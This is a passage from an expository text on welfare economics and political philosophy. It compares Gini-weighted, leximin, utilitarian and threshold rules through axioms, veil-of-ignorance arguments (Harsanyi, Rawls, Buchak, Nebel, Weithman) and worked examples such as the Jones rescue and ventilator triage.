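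Without any requirement about scales, Nakada and Sakamoto find that anonymity, strong Pareto, separability, the transfer principle and a mild form of continuity leave rules with thresholds. People below a threshold have absolute priority over people above it, and within each band the rule adds up a concave function of utility. With one threshold at 5, the rule ranks (4.1, 6) above (4, 100). With no threshold, it is an ordinary sum of transformed utilities. If every fraction is a threshold, some threshold lies between any two unequal people, so the worse-off always has priority and the rule is leximin. In this setting, the utilitarian rule and leximin differ only in how continuous they are.

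Continuity also separates Gini weights from leximin when one requires only rank-separability. Sakamoto (2020) showed in *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being* that, without continuity, the axioms for Gini weights allow a family of rules he calls generalized leximin. These rules divide the positions into blocks from the bottom up, compare weighted sums for the lowest block, and move to the next block only to break a tie. If the bottom two positions form one block with equal weights, A averages 3 in that block, while B and C both average 4. The top two positions then break the tie in favour of B. A single block containing all positions gives a generalized Gini function, and a separate block for each position gives leximin.

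For the mixture of the mean and the minimum, Bossert and Kamaga use a different axiom, about composite transfers. Under this axiom, a lossless transfer to the worst-off person makes up for a transfer from a worse-off to a better-off person higher up. Together with continuity, the transfer principle and a combined form of anonymity and Pareto, it makes the ranking depend only on the mean and the minimum. Cardinal full comparability then leaves only weighted averages of the two, because they can be rescaled and shifted together, like the utilities in the two-person case.

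This principle allows some transfers from poorer to richer people. Starting from A, moving 1 unit from the third person to the worst-off and 2 units from the second-worst-off to the best-off gives (2, 3, 8, 15), with the same total. The equal mixture of mean and minimum rises from 4 to 4.5, but ordinary Gini welfare falls from 4.5 to 4.25. The principle suits someone who thinks the worst-off have a special claim and inequality among the rest does not matter. Someone who objects to taking from the person with 5 to give to the person with 13 should prefer Gini weights.

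### The Gini ordering of Lorenz curves

These theorems do not determine the sizes of the weights. In 2001 the economist Rolf Aaberge tried to derive the ordinary Gini specifically, by ranking Lorenz curves. Because a Lorenz curve records only shares of the total, such a ranking compares how equal distributions are, not how good they are overall.

Aaberge combined standard axioms from decision theory with dominance, under which a Lorenz curve that is nowhere lower than another is at least as good. Two further axioms require that if one curve is at least as good as another, averaging each with the same third curve preserves that ranking. One axiom covers vertical averaging, which takes the mean of the shares of the total that go to the poorest tenth, half and so on. The other covers horizontal averaging, which takes the mean of the population shares, counted from the poorest, that hold a tenth,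 half and so on of the total.

Aaberge's proof used two intermediate theorems, one for each kind of averaging, that were supposed to show that the ranking follows a weighted sum with well-behaved weights. Wei (2026), in *Measure of Morality*, gave a counterexample to both. For vertical averages, the counterexample multiplies the height of the Lorenz curve at population share u by u^(−3/2) and adds up the results. The multiplier grows without limit as u approaches 0, but the total stays finite because the height of the curve never exceeds u.

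Such a ranking satisfies all the axioms for vertical averages but is very sensitive to small groups with nothing. If the poorest 1 per cent have nothing and everyone else has an equal share, the score is 0.364 below that of perfect equality. If only the poorest 0.01 per cent have nothing, the score is still 0.040 below. With the well-behaved weights that Aaberge assumed, the shortfall would shrink roughly in proportion to the group, as the Gini coefficient does when it falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. The counterexample for horizontal averages has a similar problem at the top of the distribution.

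The counterexamples invalidated Aaberge's proof but did not refute its conclusion, because neither satisfies both averaging axioms. Wei first repaired the proof by adding an axiom that limits how sharply the ranking can fall near perfect equality, but later judged this axiom ad hoc. *A Proof for Generalized Egalitarianism* (Wei, October 2026) proves, without the added axiom, that any ranking satisfying the original kinds of axiom must order Lorenz curves by the area beneath them, which is the same as ordering them by the Gini coefficient.

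The horizontal axiom excludes other weights. In the single-parameter family, δ = 3 satisfies the vertical axiom but not the horizontal one, because its score is a sum of squares of population shares, and averaging does not preserve ties between sums of squares. For example, the pairs (0, 5) and (3, 4) both have squares that sum to 25, but averaging each with (1, 5) gives (0.5, 5) and (2, 4.5), whose squares sum to 25.25 and 24.25. Wei uses the same idea for smooth weights, changing a curve slightly in two separate places to show that the axiom can hold only if every point of the Lorenz curve has the same weight, which gives the plain area.

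For a fixed total, the theorem therefore selects the ordinary Gini weights from the generalized class. It does not determine how much total utility a planner should give up for equality, since Lorenz curves omit the total. Wei notes that the egalitarian judgement enters through dominance, which all generalized Gini functions respect, so the choice among them depends on the two averaging axioms. Vertical averaging resembles Weymark's independence axiom, but horizontal averaging has no equally clear ethical motive. Someone who prefers δ = 3 because it favours transfers near the bottom can reject the horizontal axiom without obvious inconsistency.

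## Arguments from behind a veil of ignorance

Weymark's axioms allow any weights that never rise with rank, from the utilitarian rule to maximin. Veil-of-ignorance arguments try to narrow the choice by imagining someone who must choose a society without knowing which of its members they will be. For this person, each policy is a gamble. Choosing A = (1, 5, 9, 13) could leave them with 1, 5, 9 or 13. If fairness requires choosing in ignorance of one's own place, the best rule for comparing such gambles is also the best rule for comparing distributions.

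Three versions of the argument lead to three different rules. John Harsanyi's chooser compares averages and, in the example, picks A. John Rawls's chooser compares the worst places and picks C = (4, 4, 4, 4). Lara Buchak's chooser gives worse places more weight and can pick B = (3, 5, 7, 7).

### Harsanyi: equal chances and expected utility

The economist John Harsanyi proposed his version of the argument in the 1950s, before Rawls had published on the subject. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, restates it with the example of someone who prefers capitalism because they are a wealthy capitalist and would be a minor official under socialism. This preference is personal, but it would be a moral judgement if they chose as though they had an equal chance of taking anyone's place in either society.

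Harsanyi adds that a rational person maximises expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. If the person has a 1/n chance of being each of n people, expected utility equals mean utility, so the argument leads to the utilitarian rule.

The chooser also has to imagine having other people's tastes. To judge whether a fish-rich diet suits the students in a dormitory, the chooser must ask whether they like fish. Harsanyi thinks such comparisons make sense because the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences, so if I had your biology and history, I would presumably have your preferences too.

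Harsanyi measures utility by choices under risk. If someone is indifferent between one outcome for certain and an even chance of two others, the utility of the first is halfway between the utilities of the other two. Rawls objected that utilities measured this way reflect people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that these utilities show how much people want things. For example, someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must value the $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as the $5.

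This dispute affects the case for Gini weights. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of their income, and they judge gambles by average utility. They are then indifferent between a certain income of 25 and an even chance of 0 or 100, although the gamble's average income is 50. Their utilities already reflect their strong caution about money. If the numbers in A were measured this way, then on Harsanyi's theory there is no reason to give the low ones extra weight.

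### Rawls: no chances at all

The choosers in Rawls's thought experiment, whom he calls the "parties" in the "original position", know less than Harsanyi's chooser. They do not know their class, their talents, their aims in life or which society they belong to. Rawls accepted that equal probabilities would be reasonable if the parties used any, but he denied that they should use probabilities, because they have no evidence to base them on.

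Lacking probabilities does not by itself lead to maximin. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four rules for choosing without them: maximin, treating all possibilities as equally likely, combining the best and worst outcomes of each option, and minimising the greatest possible regret, which is how much less one gets than the best available option would have given. If the four people rank in the same order under every policy, the greatest regret is 3 under A, 6 under B and 9 under C. The regret rule therefore picks A, which maximin ranks last.

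Rawls added two conditions, which Buchak quotes. The option with the best worst outcome must guarantee a level above which the parties care little about gaining more, and the worst outcomes of the other options must fall well below that level. The first condition is hard to meet when the numbers are utilities. In a move from C to A, the best-off person gains 9 units and the worst-off person loses 3. If the parties cared little about those 9 units, the numbers would be wrong. The condition is more plausible when the numbers are incomes, since extra money may matter little to someone who already has enough.

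Rawls also argued that people must be able to live with the principles they choose once the veil is lifted. The least advantaged would find it hard to accept deep inequalities just because others gain more than they lose. The better-off also give something up under his principle, but they remain more fortunate. Harsanyi replied that, under maximin, anyone above the bottom could likewise complain that their ancestors had voted to deny them a life-saving drug or an education so that the worst-off person could have a small benefit.

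The principle that Rawls's parties choose, the difference principle, is narrower than maximin over utilities.

| | Maximin over utilities | Rawls's difference principle |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Well-being | An index of primary goods, such as income and opportunity |
| Whose position counts | The single worst-off person | The least advantaged class |
| What it judges | Any outcome | The basic structure of society, meaning its main institutions |
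| Rank among other principles | None above it | Below equal basic liberties |

Someone can therefore accept Rawls's equal liberties and still replace the difference principle with Gini weights on primary goods. Rawls called such a combination a mixed conception. Because a mixed conception secures everyone's liberties, its worst outcomes are less dire, so Rawls argued against it mainly by claiming that the parties care little about gains above the guaranteed level. Buchak replies that caring substantially less about those gains is enough to meet this condition, and Gini weights already express that.

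### Harsanyi's criticism of maximin

Harsanyi's best-known example concerns someone in New York who can take a dull local job or an excellent one in Chicago, which requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is dying in a plane crash, so a person who follows maximin stays in New York, however small the risk. Suppose that death has a utility of 0, the New York job 90 and the Chicago job 100. A person who maximises expected utility flies if the chance of a crash is below 10 per cent. Harsanyi concludes that it is irrational to make all behaviour depend on very unlikely disasters, and that maximin is sensible only when it nearly agrees with expected utility.

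Harsanyi's objections to the difference principle also include a medical case. A doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi says the difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is the less fortunate of the two. Suppose the healthy patient's lifetime utility would be 60 with the drug and 25 without it, and the cancer patient's would be 21 and 20. Maximin then requires treating the cancer patient, who gains 1 unit while the healthy patient loses 35. The two-person Gini rule, with a weight of 3/4 on the lower utility and 1/4 on the higher, favors treating the healthy patient, since that choice scores 30 and the other scores 22.

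The example depends on the cancer patient having the worse life even if the other patient dies now. If both lives would be worth 20 without the drug, the minimum is 20 whoever gets it, and leximin gives the drug to the otherwise healthy patient. Rawls proposed the difference principle for the basic structure of society, not for choices between two patients, so the example counts more against maximin over utilities than against his principle.

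Rawls knew that his principle could require large sacrifices for small gains to the worst off. He defended this by appealing to Kant's demand that we treat people as ends and not merely as means. Harsanyi found the appeal forced. He argued that refusing someone resources to which they have no prior claim does not use them as a means. If it did, giving absolute priority to one person's trivial need would use everyone else as a means.

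Harsanyi also argues that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Someone offered a choice between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses acts as though the result they pick has at least an even chance. Similarly, Harsanyi says, people who follow maximin act as though they were certain, or nearly certain, to end up worst off.

A maximin chooser acts as though certain to occupy the lowest place in the ranking, but not as though certain to be a particular person. Maximin ranks (5, 5) above both (0, 10) and (10, 0). To reject (0, 10), someone who averages utilities must think their chance of being the first person is greater than one half, and to reject (10, 0) they must think it is less than one half. No single set of chances fits both choices, so a maximin chooser acts as though the chances change with each option, always to their disadvantage. The same is true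 of the Gini rule, which also ranks (5, 5) first, by 5 to 2.5.

### Buchak: equal chances and caution

Buchak keeps Harsanyi's assumptions of equal chances and comparable utilities but denies that rational people must maximise expected utility. In one example, a worker can keep a dull job with a utility of 4 or join a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20 per cent chance of failure (utility 1), a 50 per cent chance of moderate success (4), a 29 per cent chance of great success (6) and a 1 per cent chance of amazing success (7).

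The figures match the unequal society in Buchak's earlier example, with chances in place of population shares. Each layer of utility is now a possible improvement, multiplied by the chance of reaching at least that level. A cautious worker might count a chance p as p², which gives unlikely improvements less weight.

| Improvement | Size | Chance of getting it | Size × chance | Size × chance² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
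| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 4 | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.92 |
| 4 to 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 6 to 7 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Sum | | | 4.01 | 3.1001 |

The start-up has slightly higher expected utility than the dull job, 4.01 to 4. The cautious worker values the start-up at 3.1001 and keeps the dull job. Because the expected utilities are so close, a little caution is enough to reverse the choice, and the worker stays if p is raised to any power above about 1.01.

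In this theory, people's choices reflect how much they value outcomes, how likely they think the outcomes are, and how willing they are to risk worse outcomes for a chance of better ones. The curve that turns p into p² describes this willingness. With p², the New Yorker in Harsanyi's example would fly if the chance of a crash were below about 5 per cent.

Behind the veil, a person's chance of ending up in a position equals the share of the population in that position, so the risk function p² gives the ordinary Gini weights. But Buchak allows rational people to have many different risk functions, including ones that give extra weight to the best outcomes, while a society needs a single rule.

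Buchak settles on one curve by considering how we should take risks for other people. Suppose an acquaintance's shoulder is sore, and a muscle spasm and a pulled muscle are equally likely causes. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly help a pulled muscle. Some people would choose heat for themselves, but she thinks we should choose ice for the acquaintance unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

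When buying someone ice cream, it is reasonable to be guided by the flavour most people prefer, but knowing that most people would risk the heat does not justify risking it for a stranger. Under Buchak's Risk Principle, when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should therefore assume the most cautious one that is reasonable. If everyone behind the veil has this attitude, they all agree on the weights.

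Buchak defines the curve for the most cautious reasonable attitude by taking the lowest value of any reasonable curve at each point, and tentatively assumes that the result is convex, but it need not be. Suppose that two attitudes are reasonable, one that gives the ordinary Gini weights and one that averages the mean and the minimum. Among four people, the best-off person, the top two and the top three hold total weights of 1/16, 4/16 and 9/16 under the first attitude, and 2/16, 4/16 and 6/16 under the second. Taking the lower figure each time gives 1/16, 4/16 and 6/16. The weights from worst-off to best-off are then 10/16, 2/16, 3/16 and 1/16. The third-worst-off person has more weight than the second-worst-off, so the rule violates the transfer principle.

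Buchak's justification for the Risk Principle is that some people's complaints are harder to answer than others'. Anyone who could have done better under another policy is owed a reason, but the worse-off are owed a stronger one. This rules out equal weights, and it also rules out maximin, because maximin gives the better-off no reason beyond the interests of the worst-off. In Buchak's example, the better-off might accept losing 20 units so that the worse-off can gain 10, but perhaps not losing 2,000 for the same gain.

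The principle is also meant to answer Rawls's complaint that utilitarians treat a society as if it were one person trading losses now for gains later. In Buchak's theory, people may take whatever risks they like with their own lives, but society must use the cautious weights. This could explain why people seem more averse to inequality than to risk. In one study that Buchak cites, participants gave the worst-off about five times as much weight as the best-off, but most were much less cautious with their own prospects.

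### Partly known chances

Cousins's game, in which an adversary assigns the weights, offers another way to place Gini rules between Harsanyi and Rawls. Each weight can be read as the chance of becoming a particular person. With four people, Harsanyi's chooser knows that each chance is 1/4, while Rawls's chooser knows nothing about the chances. The ordinary Gini rule suits a chooser who knows only that each person's chance is between 1/16 and 7/16, and that any two people's chances add up to between 4/16 and 12/16. This chooser judges each policy by the least favourable chances within those limits.

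This pessimist and Buchak's cautious chooser rank every distribution the same way, but for different reasons, and new information can make their rankings differ. If both learn that a fair lottery will decide who becomes whom, the pessimist now knows the chances, values A at 7 and switches from B to A. The cautious chooser had already assumed equal chances and still picks B.

The worst-case assignment game mostly restates the Gini weights instead of supporting them. Defending the weights as a response to ignorance would require a reason to think that, with four people, the chance of being a particular person could be as high as 7/16 but no higher. Nobody behind the veil has such evidence, and the limits come from the weights themselves. Other limits give other rules, such as the average of the mean and the minimum. If equal chances stand for equal concern for everyone, as in one reading Harsanyi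 offers, they are not estimates and there is nothing to be unsure about. Cousins also cautions against taking the game too literally.

Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, separates the same two motives, aversion to unknown chances and caution about bad outcomes, and argues that caution is the better foundation for the difference principle. The fair lottery suggests one reason. If the principle rested on ignorance of the chances, the case for it would disappear once someone learned the size of each class.

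Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, takes unknown chances more seriously. Suppose one coin is fair and another is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. A bet on heads has the same overall chance of winning with either coin, but many people prefer the fair one. Stefánsson regards this preference as caution about the chances themselves. Since reasonable people are cautious in this way, Buchak's Risk Principle implies that people behind the veil should be too.

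Buchak's theory cannot represent this preference, so Stefánsson uses a theory in which the value of an outcome may depend on the chance it had of occurring. Behind the veil, this means that the value of a life may depend on how well-being is distributed in the society around it. In one example, a society has two groups of equal size, whose lives have utilities of 9 and 4 when considered apart from any distribution. Inequality might reduce the values of these lives to 3 and 2, so the society's value would be 2.5 instead of the utilitarian 6.5.

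The result is a broad family of egalitarian rules, which Stefánsson calls Distribution-Sensitive Utilitarianism. Its members may penalise inequality according to people's ranks, the gaps between them, or both, so the argument does not determine any weights. The family reduces to the utilitarian rule if chances no longer matter once the outcome is known. It would then be irrelevant, for instance, whether a patient who died without a kidney had had a fair chance of getting one. Stefánsson allows that the veil argument may be too sensitive to modelling choices to settle anything.

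### The case of Cat and Dan

So far each policy has led to a known distribution, but real policies have uncertain results. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, shows that this uncertainty creates a problem for Buchak's argument. Cat and Dan face four policies, each with two equally likely results. Both are cautious in the way that matches ordinary Gini weights, so each values their own prospects at 3/4 of the worse result plus 1/4 of the better one.

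| Policy | Cat and Dan in state 1 | Cat and Dan in state 2 | Gini welfare in each state | Cat's prospects | Dan's prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 32, 32 | 38 | 26 |
| Q | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 29, 39 | 39 | 29 |
| R | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 26, 38 | 32 | 32 |
| S | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31, 31 | 31 | 31 |

The obvious way to apply Gini weights, which is to score each possible distribution and then treat the two scores with the same caution, can make a planner reject an option that everyone prefers. Suppose that only P and Q are available. P has a welfare of 32 in both states, while Q scores 3/4 × 29 + 1/4 × 39 = 31.5, so the planner picks P. But Cat prefers Q by 39 to 38, and Dan prefers it by 29 to 26. They would prefer Q however cautious they were, because for any level of utility, Q gives each of them at least as good a chance of reaching it as P does. The planner rejects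 Q because its welfare score varies between the states, a risk that neither person bears.

Nebel considers two other methods. One values each person's prospects first and then applies Gini weights to the two people. The other, the veiled method, takes the view of the person behind the veil, who could be Cat or Dan in either state. It assigns these four equally likely possibilities the ordinary set of four Gini weights.

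| Method | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare in each state first | 32 | 31.5 | 29 | 31 |
| Each person's prospects first | 29 | 31.5 | 32 | 31 |
| All four possibilities at once | 30 | 32 | 30 | 31 |

The methods lead to different policies. Valuing each person's prospects first is consistent with what Cat and Dan both want, but it leads to choosing R over Q even though Q turns out better in either state. In state 1 the sorted utilities are 28 and 32 under Q, and 24 and 32 under R. In state 2 they are 32 and 60 under Q, and 32 and 56 under R. A planner using this method would even refuse to be told the state before choosing, because knowing it would lead to choosing Q.

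The veiled method picks Q, which seems right, but it has both faults in other choices. If only P and S are available, it picks S, although P has the higher Gini welfare in both states. If only R and S are available, it picks S, although Cat and Dan both prefer R. Nebel argues that Buchak's chooser would have to use this method, since someone who doesn't know who they are has no reason to treat uncertainty about their identity separately from uncertainty about the world.

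Nebel traces the problem to separability. Under Gini weights, people whom a choice does not affect can change which option is better. Under Buchak's theory of risk, possible results that both options share can do the same. The utilitarian rule avoids the conflict if Cat and Dan maximise expected utility, because an average of averages is the same in any order. Maximin also avoids it if both people judge their own prospects by the worst result, because the lowest of the lowest utilities is the same in any order. The three methods then agree that P, R and S are worth 24 and Q is worth 28. Among the rules discussed here, the conflict affects those between the utilitarian rule and maximin.

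One possible reply is that a planner should sometimes override what everyone prefers for the sake of equality. But Buchak does not value equality in itself, and justifies the weights by what society owes to each person. Another reply is to drop the caution about states and average the welfare scores, which would favour Q over P by 34 to 32. But the planner would then take risks that everybody rejects. Given a choice between a certain (3, 3) and an even chance of (0, 0) or (8, 8), the planner would choose the gamble, by 4 to 3, while Cat and Dan would each value it at only 2.

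Buchak's article considers only policies with known results, so a defender could limit the argument to those and look for a separate principle for risky ones. Nebel thinks the cases cast doubt on using the veil to derive Gini weights from Buchak's theory of risk, but does not think they refute either the weights or the theory.

### Do the parties know the chances?

Weithman disputes the premise of equal chances that Buchak adopts from Harsanyi. When society is deciding how to distribute primary goods, many people share the same position, so the chance of occupying a position depends on how many people are in it. The parties would have to know the size of every class under each principle they consider. To predict those sizes under a principle that maximises average utility, for example, they would need to know what wages would attract enough firefighters and teachers. That depends on how people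 value leisure, how prone they are to envy and how well labour markets work.

Buchak anticipated the objection in the 2023 article. Suppose we discovered that a certain arrangement always puts 60 per cent of people in the upper class and 20 per cent in each of the other two. Knowing this would not tempt anyone to favour their own interests, so Buchak sees no reason to hide it from the parties. If class sizes do not matter morally, the decision rule can ignore them.

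Weithman replies that the veil has to do more than prevent bias. The parties are choosing the most basic principles of justice, and people should be able to use those principles to criticise any feature of a society, including unequal bargaining power in its labour market. If the parties based Gini weights on the class sizes that such features produce, they would take those features for granted. Weithman accepts that Buchak's framework may suit narrower questions that require facts about a particular society, such as how to ration medical resources.

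The disagreement is therefore partly about what the veil is for. Moehler (2018) makes the same point about the original debate in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*. Rawls's version expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, whereas Harsanyi's expresses impersonality, so whether to allow probabilities is a question for political philosophy as well as decision theory.

A defender of Gini weights might answer Weithman that the parties don't need to know the class sizes in advance. They could adopt the rule itself, which would pick the arrangement with the highest score once the sizes were known. This works for the utilitarian rule, because an arrangement with the highest mean in every possible society also has the highest mean overall. It does not work for Gini weights. If the two states in Nebel's example are two societies the parties might belong to, the rule would pick P over S in both,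 but the parties behind the veil would prefer S.

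## What the weights imply for hard choices, and how people judge them

The veil arguments do not settle which weights to use, because each depends on premises that its critics reject. Another way to judge the rules is to apply them to hard cases and ask whether the verdicts are acceptable.

### One large gain or many small ones

Suppose a planner in a society of 1,000 people can either raise the worst-off person from 0 to 100 or give a small gain to each of the other 999, who all have more than 100. With the ordinary Gini weights, the worst-off person has about 0.2 per cent of the total weight, so raising that person to 100 adds about 0.2 to the score. A gain of just over 0.2 to each of the others adds more. The table shows the gain to each of the others that would match a gain of 100 for the worst-off person.

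| Rule | 1,000 people | A million people |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| Ordinary Gini | 0.20 | 0.0002 |
| Single-parameter family, δ = 10 | 1.01 | 0.001 |
| Half mean, half minimum | 100.2 | 100 |
| Maximin and leximin | no gain is enough | no gain is enough |

The ordinary Gini threshold is only about twice the utilitarian one. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* quotes a case by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in which this is uncomfortable. Jones is trapped in a television transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour to run. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching. Suppose waiting would lower Jones's welfare by 100 units, the interruption would lower each viewer's by 0.1, and Jones is the worst-off either way.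 A utilitarian would wait if there were more than 1,000 viewers, and a planner with ordinary Gini weights would wait if there were more than about 2,000.

Maximin always requires rescuing Jones, but as the discussion of Hammond equity showed, it can also justify great sacrifices by everyone else for one person's tiny gain. In 2010 the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden called this danger the tyranny of non-aggregation. They called the opposite danger, in which many small gains justify a great sacrifice by one badly off person, the tyranny of aggregation.

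It is surprisingly hard to avoid both. Suppose a planner accepts two principles:

- A gain of 10 for one poor person outweighs a loss of 1 for each of any number of rich people.
- Gains of 10 for any five people outweigh a loss of 1 for one person.

In a society of 11 poor people and 605 rich ones, applying the first principle once for each poor person gives every poor person 10 units and takes 11 from every rich person. The second principle is then applied 121 times, each time taking 1 unit from a poor person and giving 10 to each of a new group of five rich people. Every poor person loses 11 units this way, and every rich person gains 10. Everyone ends up 1 unit worse off than at the start, although each step counted as an improvement. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* proves the general result, which needs only weak Pareto besides the two principles.

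The ordinary Gini rule avoids the contradiction by violating both principles. Jones's case shows that it violates the first. It violates the second because the best-off have so little weight. Among 1,000 people, gains to the five best-off outweigh a loss of 1 to the worst-off person only if they exceed about 80 each, and among a million people the threshold is about 80,000 each. The rule therefore gives substantial weight to small gains for a large share of the population, but little weight to large gains for a few people at the top.

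A weaker version of the second principle requires the gainers to make up a large enough share of the population. Ordinary Gini satisfies this version, but no rule can satisfy both it and the first principle along with weak Pareto, the transfer principle and the requirement that copying everyone leaves rankings unchanged. Every generalized Gini rule that uses one curve for population shares meets those three conditions, so each must fail at least one of the two principles. Even the mixture of the mean and the minimum fails the first. It protects a single worst-off person in a society of any size, but if two people share the lowest place, helping one of them does not raise the minimum. In a society of a million, a loss of just over 0.0001 to each of the others would then outweigh a gain of 100 to that person under the equal mixture.

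Fleurbaey and Tungodden avoid the problem by dropping the copying requirement. Their geometric Gini rule divides the weight by a fixed number above 1 at each step up the ranking. If that number is 1.01, the combined weight of everyone else is never more than 100 times that of the worst-off person, however many people there are. A gain of 100 to the worst-off therefore outweighs a loss of 1 to each of any number of others.

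When weights fall by a constant ratio from the worst-off person upwards, most of a large population hardly counts. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* compares a society in which a million people all have 100 with one in which one person has 90, 999 people have 100 and the other 999,000 have 300. If each weight is the previous one divided by 1.01, the rule prefers the first society, because the 999,000 people together have about half of 1 per cent of the worst-off person's weight. The paper concludes that rules of this kind have much the same flaw as maximin.

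If we keep the copying requirement and strengthen the protection for individuals, we get leximin. Suppose that for any gain to a worse-off person, there is some loss so small that it cannot outweigh the gain, no matter how many better-off people suffer it. For example, if a gain of 1 outweighs any number of losses of 0.01, we can take 1,000 copies of the population and help each copy of the worse-off person in turn. Each of these people gains 1, while every better-off person loses 0.01 a thousand times, or 10 in total. By the copying requirement, a gain of 1 to one person in the original population then outweighs a loss of 10 to each better-off person, and more copies justify larger losses. The paper proves that leximin is the only rule that satisfies this principle, the copying requirement, anonymity and strong Pareto.

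The paper instead proposes a rule with a poverty threshold. The score is the mean minus a multiple of people's total shortfall below the threshold, and the multiple can vary with population size. Suppose the threshold is 20, the total shortfall has a weight of 0.2 and the mean a weight of 0.8. Raising one person from 5 to 15 then adds at least 2 to the score, while a loss of 1 to everyone else subtracts less than 0.8, whatever the population size. A gain of 10 to everyone else still outweighs a loss of 1 to the poor person.

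This rule can also favor making one person much worse off to benefit everyone else. With a threshold of 0 and the same weights, a society in which one person has a utility of −100 and everyone else has 200 scores about 140, while one in which that person has 0 and everyone else has 100 scores about 80. The paper calls this judgement morbid. It suggests capping how much high utilities can add to the mean, though large gains to the well-off would then count for almost nothing.

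### Rank or distance

Gini weights depend only on rank, while the relative weights implied by a sum of logarithms depend on the ratio between two people's levels. The table compares the two approaches for pairs of people, using the ordinary Gini weights. Priority is the weight on a gain to the worse-off person relative to the weight on an equal gain to the other.

| Utilities | Priority for the worse-off: Gini | Priority for the worse-off: logarithms | Equal level that is as good: Gini | Equal level that is as good: logarithms |
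|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | 3 | 1.1 | 10.25 | 10.49 |
| 10 and 1,010 | 3 | 101 | 260 | 100.5 |
| 1,000 and 2,000 | 3 | 2 | 1,250 | 1,414 |

Prioritarianism is the view that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms. Its supporters can object to the Gini weights in two cases. People with 10 and 11 are almost equally badly off, so weighting one three times as much as the other seems arbitrary. Someone with 1,000 may have an excellent life, so it is unclear why being behind a person with 2,000 should give them the same claim as someone with 10. A defender of rank weights can answer that the claim is comparative, and that having less than someone else is a reason for concern even if both live well. The defender can also point out that the logarithm needs a meaningful zero of utility, which rank weights do not.

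A planner could instead penalize the gap directly, for example by subtracting half the variance of utilities from the mean. This penalty grows with the square of the gap, so the planner would rank (1, 1), which scores 1, above (1, 10), which scores −4.6. That violates the strong Pareto principle. Gini weights also penalize gaps, but they avoid this violation because their penalty grows only in proportion to the gap.

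Health economists sometimes use both kinds of priority. Robson, Harlass and Brück (2026), in *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands*, weight a gain to person i relative to person j by

(ωᵢ/ωⱼ) × (hⱼ/hᵢ)^ε,

where h is healthy life expectancy, ω is a weight that depends on a person's rank in income, and ε measures aversion to unequal health. With equal income weights and ε = 5.36, a gain to a group that expects 62 healthy years counts 2.6 times as much as a gain to a group that expects 74. If the first group expected 73 years, the ratio would be only 1.08. A rank weight on health would be the same in both cases.

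### Triage: priority that changes with overall welfare

In ordinary times doctors often treat the sickest patients first, but in an emergency they may give scarce equipment to those most likely to survive. New York State's 2015 guidelines for an influenza pandemic prioritize saving the most lives when there are too few ventilators. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, build a welfare function that reproduces this shift. Like Gini rules, it takes the worst case over a set of weights, but the set expands as society's welfare rises and shrinks towards equal weights as welfare falls.

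Their example has one ventilator and two patients. Suppose the weaker patient has a 0.1 chance of survival, the stronger has a 0.5 chance, and a ventilator doubles either chance. Giving it to the stronger patient produces survival chances of (0.1, 1), with a mean of 0.55. Giving it to the weaker patient produces (0.2, 0.5), with a mean of 0.35. The utilitarian rule favours the stronger patient and maximin favours the weaker. With weights of 3/4 on the lower chance and 1/4 on the higher, the Gini rule also favours the stronger patient, by 0.325 to 0.275.

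A simple switch between the two rules can leave the planner with no consistent choice. Suppose that the planner is a utilitarian in a crisis, when welfare is below 0.4, and follows maximin otherwise. If the planner acts as a utilitarian, welfare is 0.55, so the planner should follow maximin, but following maximin gives welfare of 0.2, at which the planner should be a utilitarian.

Echenique and colleagues therefore require the welfare level that determines the weights to equal the level that those weights produce. In their illustration, a welfare level v, between 0 and 1, gives the minimum a weight of v and the mean a weight of 1 − v. Setting v = (1 − v) × mean + v × minimum and solving gives

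v = mean / (1 + mean − minimum).

The next example is a large population in which 17 per cent of patients are weaker and the rest stronger, with the same survival chances as before. An efficient policy treats as many stronger patients as possible. A fair policy treats all the weaker patients first and gives the remaining ventilators to stronger patients. The table shows each policy's score when there are ventilators for a quarter and for half of the patients.

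| Rule | Ventilators for 25%: efficient / fair | Ventilators for 50%: efficient / fair |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | **0.557** / 0.489 | **0.682** / 0.614 |
| Maximin | 0.1 / **0.2** | 0.1 / **0.2** |
| Ordinary Gini | 0.407 / **0.410** | **0.501** / 0.461 |
| Welfare-dependent mixture | **0.382** / 0.379 | 0.431 / **0.434** |

With the welfare-dependent rule, the planner switches to the efficient policy as ventilators become scarcer. In both columns the fair policy lowers the mean by 0.068 and raises the minimum by 0.1, so a mixture with fixed weights would rank the two policies the same way each time. The planner's choice changes only because welfare is lower in the first column.

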